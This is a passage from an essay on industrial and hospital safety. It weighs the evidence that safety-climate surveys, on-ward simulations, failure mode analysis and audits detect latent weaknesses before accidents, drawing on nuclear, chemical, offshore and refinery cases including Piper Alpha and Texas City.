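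Leveson says that when her indicators miss an accident, the organization should find out whether someone overlooked an assumption or failed to check it, and improve the whole programme. This is good practice, but it means that a single miss counts against the list of assumptions and never against the method. She describes her own experience of the method as anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluation. The most damaging result for the method would be that assumptions had broken down just as often at plants that ran safely for years as at plants that had accidents.

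## Whether measured weaknesses precede accidents

Reason's 1990 test measures predictive validity, which is how well a score taken now separates organizations that will later have accidents from those that will not. The same test would also work for Leveson's assumptions.

Most researchers who have tried to measure such weaknesses were studying safety climate, which the psychologist Dov Zohar defined as employees' perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices. They ask staff how far they agree with statements, such as that the site does routine housekeeping well, and average the answers for each site. Many of the statements describe latent conditions, such as backlogs of work or out-of-date drawings. But the answers are opinions, and a crew that has grown used to a weakness may not give it a low score.

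### Tripod and its hospital version

Tripod Delta should provide the most direct evidence, because Reason helped to develop it for this purpose, but the published case for it is thin. Van Beuzekom, Boer and colleagues, including Hudson from the original Tripod team, reviewed the approach for anaesthetists in *Patient safety* (2012). They wrote that the effect of individual latent risk factors on workplace and patient safety was unknown, and presented Tripod as the most significant attempt to do better. They cited a 1991 conference paper on the validity of Tripod profiles from North Sea gas platforms but did not report its results.

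The Leiden researchers also built a version for hospitals, the Leiden Operating Theatre and Intensive Care Scale, which has ten latent risk factors. Training, procedures, incompatible goals and housekeeping come from Tripod. The additions include staffing, teamwork and situational awareness (how well a team knows what is going on and what comes next). The researchers compiled the list partly by analysing questionnaire answers statistically and partly by adapting the oil industry's categories.

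Researchers had already used an early version of Tripod to compare two intensive care wards, and van Beuzekom and colleagues explain that such comparisons can show that units have different profiles. Prediction requires such differences, because a questionnaire on which every ward scored the same could not predict anything. But they do not show that patients come to more harm on the ward with the worse profile.

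Much of Van Beuzekom and colleagues' evidence for the individual factors comes from studies that started with a bad outcome and looked for its causes. In one analysis of surgical errors that had led to malpractice claims, the leading causes, at 41 per cent, were lack of experience and lack of technical competence. Van Beuzekom and colleagues warn that the insurers had accepted these claims, so the sample may favour causes for which somebody was liable. Observers of ordinary operations classed 31 per cent of all communications as failures, so many operations that go well must include a communication failure.

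The authors also thought safety had too many dimensions to express as a single figure. If they are right, Reason was wrong to hope for an organizational equivalent of a blood pressure reading, though a profile of ten scores could still pass his test.

### Accidents also change the answers

In 1986, R. L. Brown and H. Holmes found that workers who had seen an accident rated their managers' concern for safety lower than other workers did. Unconcerned managers may have made the accidents more likely, or the accidents may have lowered the workers' opinion of their managers. The experiments on hindsight make the second explanation plausible, but a survey taken after an accident cannot show which explanation is correct.

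Most of the research has the problem that the injuries happened before the survey. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis that pooled 53 results from many studies, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that this was true of 42 of them. Researchers work in this order because records of past injuries are already on file, whereas recording future injuries takes a year or more.

Only the remaining 11 results bear on Reason's test. All of them compared groups (work teams, sites or whole companies). The average correlation between a worse climate and more injuries afterwards was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. When the injuries came before the survey, the correlation was 0.29 for groups and only 0.16 for individual workers.

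Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries and scores influence each other, with injuries having the slightly stronger effect. Persistent bad management could also explain the correlations. A site that is badly run for several years will have more injuries and lower scores whichever the researchers measure first, so the two correlations will be about equal even if nobody's opinion changes.

The figures for serious injuries look more like a real effect of accidents on opinion. In studies that counted only injuries needing more than first aid, the backward correlation, between injuries and low scores afterwards, was 0.39, compared with 0.19 in studies that included minor injuries. The forward correlation, between low scores and later injuries, was 0.08, compared with 0.26. This would count against Reason, but the 0.08 is based on two results with a combined sample of 50, and the margins of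 error overlap.

Earlier meta-analyses reported higher figures. Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of 0.39 between group climate and accidents or injuries across six studies, but did not separate climate measured before the accidents from climate measured afterwards. Sharon Clarke (2006) did separate them and found a stronger correlation when climate was measured first, at about a third compared with 0.22, but she combined results for individuals and groups. The 0.24 is the best of these estimates for judging Reason's test because it keeps both distinctions.

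### What a correlation of 0.24 looks like

In a hypothetical study, 100 sites take a survey and a researcher counts their injuries over the following year. If scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.24, about 6 of the 20 worst-scoring sites will be among the 20 with the highest injury rates. If scores were unrelated to injury rates, chance alone would put about 4 of them there.

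The other 14 of the sites with the most injuries will come from the 80 that scored better, so a regulator who visited only the 20 worst scorers would miss most of the high-injury sites. A regulator who can visit only 20 sites should still choose the worst scorers, since about 30 per cent of them will be among the sites with the most injuries, compared with 17 per cent of the rest.

### Chemical plants, reactors and oil platforms

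Cuts and sprains are very different from the disasters that Reason wrote about. Three groups of studies count fires, reactor shutdowns, and leaks of oil and gas, which are more like those disasters.

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) studied 62 sites of one multinational chemical manufacturer. At these sites, 7,728 employees answered 12 questions in 2007, and the researchers compared each site's average answers with its incidents in the year before and the year after. Using a single company was a good choice because every site used the same definitions to record incidents.

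Staff ratings of housekeeping were the best predictor of later accidents. Sites where staff rated housekeeping as poor had more small fires in the following year (a correlation of 0.44) and more moderately serious spills and releases (0.42). Staff who said that managers fixed safety problems promptly also tended to work at sites with fewer later fires and releases.

Most of the other questions predicted little. Of the 144 correlations between the 12 questions and 12 types of later incident, only five were statistically significant, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance. There is still some evidence of a real relationship, because all five involved the same two questions, housekeeping and prompt repair, and a correlation as high as 0.44 would be unusual even among 144. Ten correlations with earlier incidents were significant. Payne and colleagues thought the survey worked about equally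 well in both directions, but these counts suggest that its answers were slightly more closely related to past incidents than to later ones.

Two of the questions came from a survey that an independent panel ran at BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion. One was about prompt repair, and the other was about whether operators had the power to shut equipment down when a safety device failed. Answers to the second question had no relationship with later incidents. Payne and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone at the well-run company they studied already had that power, so the answers would not differ much between sites.

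Housekeeping's success as a predictor makes the results hard to use for choosing repairs. In the ILO article's example of four accidents, housekeeping was a minor contributor. It may still be an excellent sign of wider neglect, because a site that leaves rubbish on the floor may also be neglecting its valves, and staff can see the floor. Managers who responded by cleaning the floor would improve the score but might leave the valves neglected.

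*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) probably provides the best evidence from a single industry. Two of the three researchers worked for the American nuclear regulator and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which owned the data. In the summer of 2010 they surveyed 63 sites, 97 per cent of the country's operating nuclear plants. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and got 2,876 usable replies. They compared each site's average score on 60 questions with 11 measures of its performance in 2011.

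| Measure of performance in 2011 | Correlation with a worse score in 2010 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | 0.45 | Yes |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | 0.36 | Yes |
| Production lost through unplanned events | 0.31 | Yes |
| Degree of extra oversight by the regulator | 0.30 | Yes |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | 0.27 | Yes |
| Inspection findings about how the site resolves problems | 0.27 | Yes |
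| Recurring problems that the site was slow to address | 0.26 | Yes |
| Accidents to staff | 0.25 | No |
| Events caused by human error | 0.22 | No |
| All inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | 0.20 | No |
| Inspection findings about human performance | 0.12 | No |

Every correlation is in the direction Reason would expect, but the estimates are imprecise. With 63 sites, the correlation of 0.27 for unplanned shutdowns is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.5.

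Morrow and colleagues noted that the accident rate was the only measure with no significant relationship to overall scores in either year, and suggested that it has less to do with safety culture than the other measures do. The 2011 figures hardly support that, because the correlations of 0.25 and 0.26 are almost the same, though only one is significant. The zero correlation for 2010 is stronger evidence for their suggestion.

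Some of the measures are less independent of the survey than others. Employees who think their managers ignore safety will give low survey scores and may also complain to the regulator, so both could reflect the same discontent. Impurities, lost production and shutdowns are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the plant.

Morrow and colleagues also entered nine parts of the survey, such as training and decision-making, into one calculation. Together these accounted for 20 per cent of the differences between sites in unplanned shutdowns in 2011. But nine predictors will fit 63 sites fairly well by chance, and the standard correction for this lowers the figure to 6 per cent.

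The events closest to a disaster come from Norwegian oil and gas installations, where a hydrocarbon leak, an escape of oil or gas, can be the first step towards a fire or explosion. Norway's offshore industry has reported leaks to the authorities since 1996 and has surveyed staff on all its installations since 2002. Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors*, found significant correlations between the number of leaks and indicators of safety climate. Their result deserves some caution because they also reported that several earlier attempts to find the causes of such events in these data had been inconclusive, although theirs was the most extensive attempt.

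*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) measured safety climate before counting leaks, which is the order Reason's test requires. It used a survey of 2,188 people at one company and counted leaks on 28 installations over the next 12 months. Installations with worse survey scores had more leaks. Later, Aalberg, Kvalheim and colleagues tried to predict leaks and spills from eight rounds of surveys between 2001 and 2015, with a total of 49,500 respondents. They concluded only that the results gave "some support" to the idea. An earlier study of 13 installations by Kathryn Mearns and colleagues (2003) found correlations with accidents in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant.

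### Whether a survey adds anything to the accident record

A manager could predict next year's accidents fairly well from last year's, without a survey. A plant that had several unplanned shutdowns in early 2010 might have a demoralized staff by the summer and more shutdowns in 2011. Its low survey score would then precede the later shutdowns but add no information beyond what was already in the records. Morrow and colleagues did not adjust the 2011 results for performance in 2010, so earlier performance could explain part of what they found.

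A Danish study, *Is perception of safety climate a relevant predictor for occupational accidents?* (2018), followed 3,864 manual workers. They answered five questions about safety climate in 2012, and in 2014 they reported whether an accident in the past year had kept them off work for more than a day. The more safety climate problems workers had named in 2012, the more likely they were to report an accident in 2014. This held in an analysis that adjusted for age, sex, occupation, lifestyle and accidents reported in 2012.

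The odds of an accident were 2.22 times as high for workers who had named three or more problems as for those who had named none. If 5 per cent of the workers who had named no problems had an accident during the year, about 10 per cent of those who had named three or more would have one, and nearly 90 per cent of them would still have none.

This is good evidence that the answers reflect more than memories of past accidents. It is weaker evidence about organizations, because the same person supplied both the score and the outcome. Someone who notices and remembers every problem may report more bad management and more accidents.

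A five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin (2006) was less encouraging. A group's safety climate predicted how motivated its members were to work safely, motivation influenced how they behaved, and behaviour predicted the next year's accidents, but climate itself did not predict accidents. The researchers attributed this to the number of steps between climate and accidents. Latent conditions are by definition several steps from the accident, so any prediction based on them should be weakened in the same way.

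### Small accidents standing in for large ones

These studies left out disasters because almost none occurred. The chemical company's top severity class included any incident with more than $150,000 of property damage, and incidents in that class were so rare that Payne and colleagues had to exclude them. The next class down had only about six fires across 62 sites in the year after the survey. Housekeeping had predicted small fires well but had almost no relationship with these more serious ones, though six fires are too few to show whether the relationship had really disappeared.

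The nuclear figures have the same limit. An unplanned shutdown is a sign that something unexpected happened, but it is also a defence working as intended. To learn whether low scores precede reactor accidents, researchers would need data on reactor accidents. If, for illustration, each plant had one serious accident every 1,000 years on average, researchers following 63 plants would have to wait about 160 years for ten accidents.

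Researchers could not run the survey once and then wait, because its answers become outdated. Beus and colleagues pooled studies that had counted injuries for about nine months on average, and found that the correlation between safety climate and later injuries was weaker when the counting period was longer. This fits Cook's picture of weaknesses that keep changing. Too few serious accidents happen in a short period, but over a long one the organization itself changes. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the survey every year at a very large number of sites and pool the results.

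Minor accidents are a reasonable substitute for major ones if both have the same causes. Beus and colleagues cite other writers who say that a pattern of minor injuries often comes before a severe one. This is plausible for some hazards, such as falls, since a worker who falls from a low ladder may later fall from a high one. But handrails and safety boots prevent most everyday injuries at a refinery and do nothing to control the pressure in a tank, so a company could halve its injury rate while its risk of an explosion rose. The Norwegian leaks are therefore better evidence of the risk of a major accident than minor injuries are, because a leak can lead to an explosion if the other defences also fail.

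These studies also rely on companies' injury records, which may be incomplete. An audit cited by Beus and colleagues suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries in the United States go unreported, partly because workers fear being punished or losing bonuses. Punishment is presumably more common at badly run sites. If workers there hide more injuries, those sites will look safer than they are, and researchers will measure a weaker correlation than the true one.

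No study has shown that the correlation of 0.24 holds for disasters. If it did, and 10 of 1,000 sites had a disaster in a year, about 4 of those 10 would be among the 200 worst-scoring sites. Those 200 sites would be nearly three times as likely as the others to have a disaster, but about 196 of them would not have one that year.

### How a successful repair hides a correct warning

If managers remove the weaknesses that a survey finds, the accidents that would have proved it right never happen.

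An accurate survey can look worthless if managers act on its results. Suppose that, of 100 oil platforms, the 20 with the worst scores each have a 30 per cent chance of a serious leak in the coming year, and the other 80 each have a 15 per cent chance. If nobody acted on the survey, a researcher would expect leaks on 6 of the 20 and 12 of the 80, and would rightly conclude that low scores mean greater danger. If managers worked on the 20 worst platforms and halved their risk, the expected leaks would fall to 3 of the 20 but stay at 12 of the 80, which is 15 per cent of each group. The survey would have helped to prevent three leaks, but the researcher would find no link between scores and leaks.

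The chemical company's own safety staff wrote most of the 12 questions, so they presumably read the answers. Neither Payne and colleagues nor Morrow and colleagues reported what managers did about low scores in the following months. If the managers' actions prevented accidents, the published correlations are too low.

Official attention can also push the figures the other way. The American nuclear regulator carries out extra inspections at plants whose performance has declined, and more inspections are likely to produce more findings. A plant already in trouble in 2010 could therefore have a low score that summer and many findings in 2011, partly because of the extra inspections.

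The argument about repair is correct, but a consultant whose questionnaire has failed to predict anything can always use it to claim that the clients must have fixed their problems in time. To test that claim, researchers need a record of which sites carried out repairs and when, made before anyone knows the outcome. Even then, comparing repaired sites with the rest would mislead them if managers had repaired the most dangerous sites first.

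A company with 40 low-scoring sites and enough money to repair 20 of them this year could get round this by choosing the 20 at random. Accidents at the sites that had to wait would show whether low scores precede accidents, and comparing the two groups would show whether the repairs prevented any. This would also test Hopkins's advice about prevention. The experiment would not leave more sites waiting, since the company could afford only 20 repairs anyway. It would still have to exempt any weakness too plainly dangerous to leave for a year, and those weaknesses may matter most.

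### How much of Reason's test the surveys pass

Reason wanted a "generic set of indicators", but researchers do not yet agree on one. The 29 safety climate questionnaires that Beus and colleagues examined had between 3 and 69 questions. Across the wider literature, researchers have divided safety climate into between one and twelve factors.

Staff's belief in their managers' commitment to safety is the closest thing to a general indicator. In ten results where it was measured before the injuries, its correlation with them averaged 0.30. It was also the only part of safety climate that Beus and colleagues could expect to relate to injuries in the same direction nearly everywhere. This is consistent with Kjellén's finding that top managers' concern best separated safe companies from unsafe ones. Groups that rated their safety procedures and communication highly had slightly more injuries afterwards.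 Each of those figures rests on only four results and may well be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that every weakness on the list can serve as a warning.

On average, worse questionnaire scores precede more injuries. But Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in any given setting could lie anywhere between 0.65 and a weak relationship in the opposite direction, with worse scores preceding fewer injuries. A questionnaire that predicts injuries on average may therefore not predict them in a particular industry, such as ferries.

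The evidence covers a fair range of systems, including factories, chemical plants, reactors and offshore platforms, but a much narrower range of accidents. For injuries, small fires and leaks, Reason's idea has passed a modest version of his test, though nobody has been able to run the test on the kind of disasters that led him to propose the idea.

Survey results predict accidents less well as time passes, which suggests that the group of dangerous sites may keep changing, as the group of supposedly accident-prone workers did. This does not necessarily contradict Reason's theory, because managers can create or remove a latent condition within a year, whereas accident proneness was supposed to be a permanent trait. For the theory to hold, the scores must change when the danger does. To check this, researchers would have to survey the same sites repeatedly and see whether a site has more accidents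 after its score falls than it did before.

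## Whether a search before the accident finds the weaknesses that matter

A manager whose site gets a low survey score still has to look for the particular weaknesses to repair. Some hospital teams stage emergencies on their own wards, and others meet to list the ways a procedure could go wrong. Auditors compare a site with a written standard. All of them search before the next accident, so they cannot know which of the weaknesses they find will contribute to it.

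### Rehearsing an emergency on the ward

In an in situ simulation, staff treat a mannequin where they would treat a real patient, with their usual colleagues, drugs and equipment. Afterwards they discuss what went wrong, and someone records any "latent safety threats", the hospital term for latent conditions. The term can be narrower than Reason's. Lounsbury, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *The use of healthcare simulation to identify and address latent safety threats*, note that many researchers count only threats that staff and managers had not recognized before, which would exclude a shortage that the ward's nurses already knew about.

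*Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (Knight, MacGloin and colleagues, 2018) reviews 201 such sessions run between 2008 and 2015 by the children's intensive care unit at the Royal Brompton Hospital in London. In one of them, high potassium stopped the simulated patient's heart. The staff had no insulin available, though it is an essential part of the emergency treatment. They were also unaware of the protocol, and some did not know how to use the defibrillator. The unit set up defibrillator workshops and arranged for the pharmacy to supply insulin.

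Knight and colleagues recorded 44 threats, or one for every 4.6 sessions. Other hospitals have reported far more. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* lists 106 different threats from 74 simulations, or about 1.4 per simulation. *Interdisciplinary in situ simulation-based medical education in the emergency department* reports more than ten per simulation in an emergency department in Nepal, and compares this with one for every 1.2 simulations in an American department. *Using in Situ Simulation to Identify Latent Safety Threats in Emergency Medicine* (2024) reviewed 15 studies. The highest figure was 43 per simulated case, which came from combining several methods with observers and participants from different professions.

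The highest of these rates is nearly 200 times the lowest, and the wards are unlikely to differ that much in safety. The searchers probably differed in how hard they looked and how they counted. The team that reported 106 threats began with hundreds and merged the duplicates, so its counting rule alone reduced the total severalfold. A third of the 66 studies that Lounsbury and colleagues reviewed did not explain how the threats were identified. A working group of the Society for Simulation in Healthcare found no published standards for collecting, reporting or fixing such threats (Washock, Nimmo and colleagues, 2026, *Position Statement*).

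Staff also tend to cancel rehearsals when the department is full. This is sensible, but it means they seldom search for weaknesses when a weakness is most likely to do harm.

### Whether the threats became real incidents

Knight and colleagues compared their 44 threats with 1,946 safety incidents that staff reported on the same unit over eight years. Only 24 of the incidents, about 1 per cent, resembled a threat from a simulation, and 34 of the 44 threats never appeared in an incident report.

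Knight and colleagues saw this as a strength of simulation, because it had exposed problems that the reporting system missed. It could also mean that most of the threats would never have hurt anyone. The figures cannot show whether this is so, because staff report only a minority of incidents and are unlikely to report that they do not know how to use a defibrillator. The 1 per cent is also not as bad as it looks. Nearly two thirds of the incidents that the researchers could sort by cause concerned medication, and most of those were recording errors or spillages, which a simulated cardiac arrest is not designed to find.

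About half of the 24 matching incidents had happened before the simulation that exposed the same problem, which is unsurprising because the team based its scenarios on real events. Those earlier incidents show only that the simulations could reproduce problems that were already known.

A much more impressive match came from a rehearsal of catastrophic blood loss, which the unit ran with the hospital's blood laboratory. During the rehearsal, someone collected the wrong blood, and staff used a drug chart to check the patient's identity. Before the team rehearsed the scenario again, a real child on the unit received blood intended for another child. The team had found a weakness that mattered, but finding it did not prevent the error.

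Some fixes seem to have worked. An emergency buzzer failed in a simulation after three similar failures in real use. The unit began testing its buzzers regularly, and staff reported no more failures. Other fixes did not stop the problem from recurring. The unit improved its ordering after a type of breathing-monitor tubing was out of stock during a simulation, but staff reported the same shortage three more times.

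Evidence on whether simulation prevents harm to patients is mixed. Zanin, Poletto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes*, reviewed 16 studies from the care of newborns and children. In a randomized trial in Mexico, hospitals that received simulation training had 40 per cent fewer newborn deaths after eight months, after adjusting for earlier differences. A Californian programme of in situ simulation, studied in 2,626 very small babies, did not significantly change how many survived without chronic lung disease.

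Even the good results provide little evidence about latent conditions, because the purpose of most of these programmes was to train people. If fewer babies die after a year of rehearsals, the reason may be that the staff became better at resuscitation. *The Impact of Multidisciplinary In Situ Simulation-Based Team Training*, a review of work in operating theatres, similarly found that studies had not shown that in situ simulation alone improves safety.

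The most directly relevant study in Zanin and colleagues' review took place during an outbreak of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Staff at one American hospital took part in a 30-minute simulation intended to resolve latent safety threats. They cleaned their hands more reliably afterwards, and no new patients picked up the bacterium for six months. But the outbreak involved only 18 patients, and it might have ended anyway.

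### Which threats people repair

A search can prevent accidents only if somebody acts on what it finds. Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, followed 278 threats that simulations had identified at 15 places in New Zealand. Staff had resolved 28 per cent of them three months later.

Five of the researchers scored each threat for how much harm it could do and how likely it was to recur. Staff had resolved 26 per cent of the moderate risks, 30 per cent of the high ones and 32 per cent of the extreme ones, leaving 13 of the 19 extreme risks in place. Chance could easily produce differences this small, so the results don't show that hospitals dealt with the most dangerous threats first.

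The kind of threat made much more difference. Staff had resolved 48 per cent of the equipment problems but only 12 per cent of the teamwork problems. In interviews, the clinicians who ran the courses said they could deal with tangible things under their own control but lacked the time and authority to make changes across departments. Larger hospitals resolved fewer threats than smaller ones.

The staff took no part in the scoring and may never have seen the results, so they did not necessarily ignore the ranking. The scores would not have helped them much anyway, since the researchers rated 93 per cent of the threats moderate or high and none low. The true rate of repair may be below 28 per cent, because the original reports contained 885 threats and the hospitals that answered the follow-up questions may have been the ones that had acted on their threats.

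"Resolved" can also mean very different things. In an example from Washock and colleagues, staff in a simulation find that the defibrillator's adhesive pads are missing from the emergency cart. In a new programme with few resources, the nurse in charge replaces the pads. In the most developed kind of programme, the hospital revises its policy on cart contents and introduces a standard audit on every unit. Either response could be logged as one threat resolved, although only the hospital's repairs what Reason calls a type, rather than a token.

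### Listing and scoring what could go wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis is a more systematic way to rank weaknesses. It came from the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. A team from several professions draws a flowchart of a process, such as giving a drug, and lists the ways each step could fail. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe the harm would be, how likely the failure is, and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores produces a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the highest.

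Suppose one failure could kill a patient but almost never happens, and scores 10 for severity, 1 for probability and 6 for detectability. Its risk priority number, the product of the three scores, is 60. A trivial failure that happens every day could score 1, 10 and 6, which also gives 60. A manager who looked only at the final number would see no reason to deal with the lethal failure first. This is a problem for anyone trying to prevent disasters, which are severe and rare.

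Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) raise a more basic objection to this arithmetic in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. The scores are ranks, like places in a race, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. On the probability scale that their teams used, 5 meant once every six months and 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure scored 9 is about fifty times as frequent as one scored 5, but the higher score raises the risk priority number by only 80 per cent.

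Small disagreements over scores can also reorder the list. Suppose two failures are scored 3, 8 and 8 and 8, 3 and 8, with severity first. Multiplying the scores gives 192 for both, but one more point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216.

### Two teams and two antibiotics

Shebl and her colleagues tested the method in 2009 at two hospitals in the same English health service trust. Two teams worked separately on the same process: prescribing, giving and monitoring the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They largely agreed about how the work was done, and both divided it into five main steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams' scores also differed markedly, so their results would have led managers to fix different problems.

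The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch carries the mark. Here the second team listed 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or about a third. If it also found about a third of all possible failures, there were about 147 in total. The teams listed 83 different failures between them, so both missed about 64.

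The estimate assumes that every failure was equally easy to think of. Obvious failures are more likely to appear on both lists, so the teams may have missed more than 64. But some failures may have been possible at only one of the hospitals, which would make the estimate too high.

Shebl and colleagues then looked up the relevant incidents with the two drugs that staff at the trust had reported over three years, and found 22. Thirteen were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses, and in two a doctor had prescribed the drug by the wrong route. Neither team had listed missed doses, although staff reported them more often than any other failure.

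Those incidents were already on file when the teams met, so the comparison tested whether the teams could find known problems, not whether they could forecast new ones. If they had spent an hour with the incident database, both teams would have listed missed doses. Shebl and colleagues recommended that teams draw on more than their own experience.

The teams' scores did not match the incident reports either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams usually scored severity between 5 and 7, but the reported incidents had caused little or no harm. It is unclear which group was more accurate. Staff reporting an incident knew the patient had come through it, which could make the mistake seem less serious, and the teams may have been imagining the worst case.

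Shebl and colleagues still thought the method useful for helping a group understand a process, but not as the only basis for setting priorities. Its results also depend on how much time the team has. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* reports that at a radiotherapy training seminar, groups with little time for discussion mostly listed common failures from routine practice. These failures are worth preventing, but staff who regularly encounter them hardly need a formal search to find them.

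A team also normally scores each failure separately. Reason's account of accidents implies that two failures with low scores could be dangerous together, and the list would not show this.

### Audits and Piper Alpha

An auditor checks whether a site meets an existing standard. An audit is quicker than a simulation and covers more, but it finds the weaknesses that matter only if the standard includes them and the auditor looks at the work as well as the paperwork.

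Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, had a written permit system for maintenance. Workers needed a permit before they took equipment apart, and the permit was supposed to prevent anyone from using the equipment until it was reassembled. On 6 July 1988 the day crew removed a safety valve from a pump and fitted a temporary cover. The night crew did not know this and started the pump, causing a leak. The explosion and fires that followed killed 167 people.

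Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that workers on the platform had often departed from the permit procedure. A government inspector had visited in June 1988, weeks before the explosion, and had reported nothing like what the inquiry uncovered. Cullen judged the official inspections superficial and thought they had missed clear defects that an inspector could readily have found. The company's senior managers had also been too easily satisfied, because they took the lack of reported problems as a sign that the permit system was working.

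Cullen knew the outcome, and hindsight encourages words like "readily". But an inspector could have checked for this weakness without imagining any particular accident. Someone who watched a few shift changes could have seen whether the outgoing crew told the incoming crew about unfinished work. Reading the permits would have been less reliable. If one permit in 20 was defective, an inspector who read 20 chosen at random would have had a 36 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even a correctly completed permit doesn't show that the next crew was told about it.

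A single failed inspection does not show how often audits fail. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) note in *How audits fail according to accident investigations* that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how well safety audits work. They examined what investigators mean when they blame an accident partly on poor auditing. This approach leaves out any audit that led to a timely repair, because there would then have been no accident to investigate.

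On the podcast *The Safety of Work*, Hutchinson also called audits "very socio-political" because of the vested power and conflicting interests involved. The subtitle of a related paper, *Audit masquerade*, describes audits as providing "comfort rather than treatment" for serious safety problems. This could happen because an out-of-date procedure is easier to raise and fix than a staff shortage. A manager can supply a new procedure within days and close the item. An auditor who concludes that the site needs 20 more staff will have a much harder conversation, perhaps with the manager who decides whether to hire the same auditor next year.

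To find out how common this is, researchers would have to sort the corrections from audits of ordinary sites into those that changed a document and those that changed the work. They would also need independent inspections of the same sites, because when an audit leads only to new paperwork, the auditors may have missed a serious hazard or the site may have had none.

### Checking a search against what happened next

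Few of these searchers recorded which weaknesses they expected to do harm and then waited to see if they were right. The probability scores in a failure mode and effects analysis are a kind of forecast, but Shebl and colleagues could compare them only with past reports.

*Association between cardiopulmonary resuscitation audit results with in-situ simulation* comes closer to a test. The researchers scored hospital units on their handling of a simulated cardiac arrest and compared the scores with the treatment of real ones. Staff in higher-scoring units gave the first electric shock sooner and more often restarted the patient's heart and kept it beating. However, the score measured the whole team's response, so it could help a hospital decide which unit needed attention but not which weakness to repair there.

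The New Zealand hospitals could provide a better test, because 200 threats that the researchers had scored for risk were still unresolved three months after the simulations: 96 moderate, 91 high and 13 extreme. Researchers could follow those wards and count how often each threat contributes to a real incident or near miss. If the scores are accurate, the extreme threats should contribute more often or cause more harm when they do. Thirteen extreme threats are too few for a firm answer, so the researchers would also need to trace many of the other 607 threats in the original reports. They would need to warn the hospitals about any that were too dangerous to leave alone.

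## Whether recorded warnings could be told from noise

A warning written before an accident helps only if a reader at the time can tell it from the many warnings that are not followed by an accident. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, joked that after disasters such as Challenger, experts and laypeople alike can pick out the precursors with "great retrovisual acuity". To judge whether anyone could have picked them out beforehand, a researcher needs to know what else was in the files and how often similar warnings had been false alarms.

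### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess ran into a blowdown drum, a vessel whose stack opened into the air, and spilled out of the top. The vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation, found that people inside the company had been recording warnings for years.

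| Date | Who gave the warning | What they recorded | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Refinery managers | Without significant improvement, a worker would die within three to four years | Asked staff to take a bigger part in a programme of observing each other's behaviour |
| August 2002 | A study ordered by the site director | "Serious concerns" about a major incident, after more than 80 leaks of oil and gas in two years | Began a repair programme, mostly for docks, tanks and utilities |
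| September 2003 | BP's auditors | Equipment in poor condition, overdue safety actions, deficient training | Introduced a programme that dealt largely with workers' obedience to rules |
| January 2005 | Telos, a consulting firm that surveyed 1,080 employees | An "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | Accepted the findings and asked BP's executives to reverse some budget cuts |
| 15 March 2005 | The refinery's health and safety planners | The refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" | The explosion came eight days later |

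The forecast in the last entry is less remarkable than it looks, because the refinery's history made it fairly likely to come true. In November 2004, managers had shown supervisors photographs of 23 workers killed there since 1974. If each had died in a separate accident, and accidents came at a steady rate, the chance of at least one death in any 12 to 18 months would be between 54 and 68 per cent. The true figure is lower because some of the workers died together. The managers who gave the 2001 warning were also right, since three workers died in 2004, but they had blamed 90 per cent of injuries on unsafe acts.

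A warning of one death also falls well short of predicting 15. The refinery's health and safety manager came closer in an email on 20 February 2005 about being "on the verge of something bigger happening". As the Board reports them, neither warning identified the unit that would explode.

The main risks the planners named included the mechanical condition of the plant, the inspection of critical instruments, and the competence of operators and supervisors. They also wrote that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. The Board concluded that deficiencies in all these areas contributed to the explosion.

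However, many other parts of BP had similar weaknesses. In early 2004 the company's internal auditors reviewed 35 safety audits from around the world. They found that staff widely tolerated breaches of basic safety rules. They also found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 business units, so an executive who read only that review would have had reason to worry about all 28.

Other evidence did single out Texas City. By August 2004 the refinery had accounted for more than 90 per cent of BP's refinery losses that year from process safety failures, such as fires and leaks. It ranked 79th among 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was available for use. Its leaks and spills had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The Telos consultants wrote that they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment, and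 senior contractors described hazards that they would not find at neighbouring plants. By September 2004 BP's refining managers had put the refinery in their high-risk category. They had good grounds for considering Texas City their riskiest refinery, although they could not have predicted what would explode.

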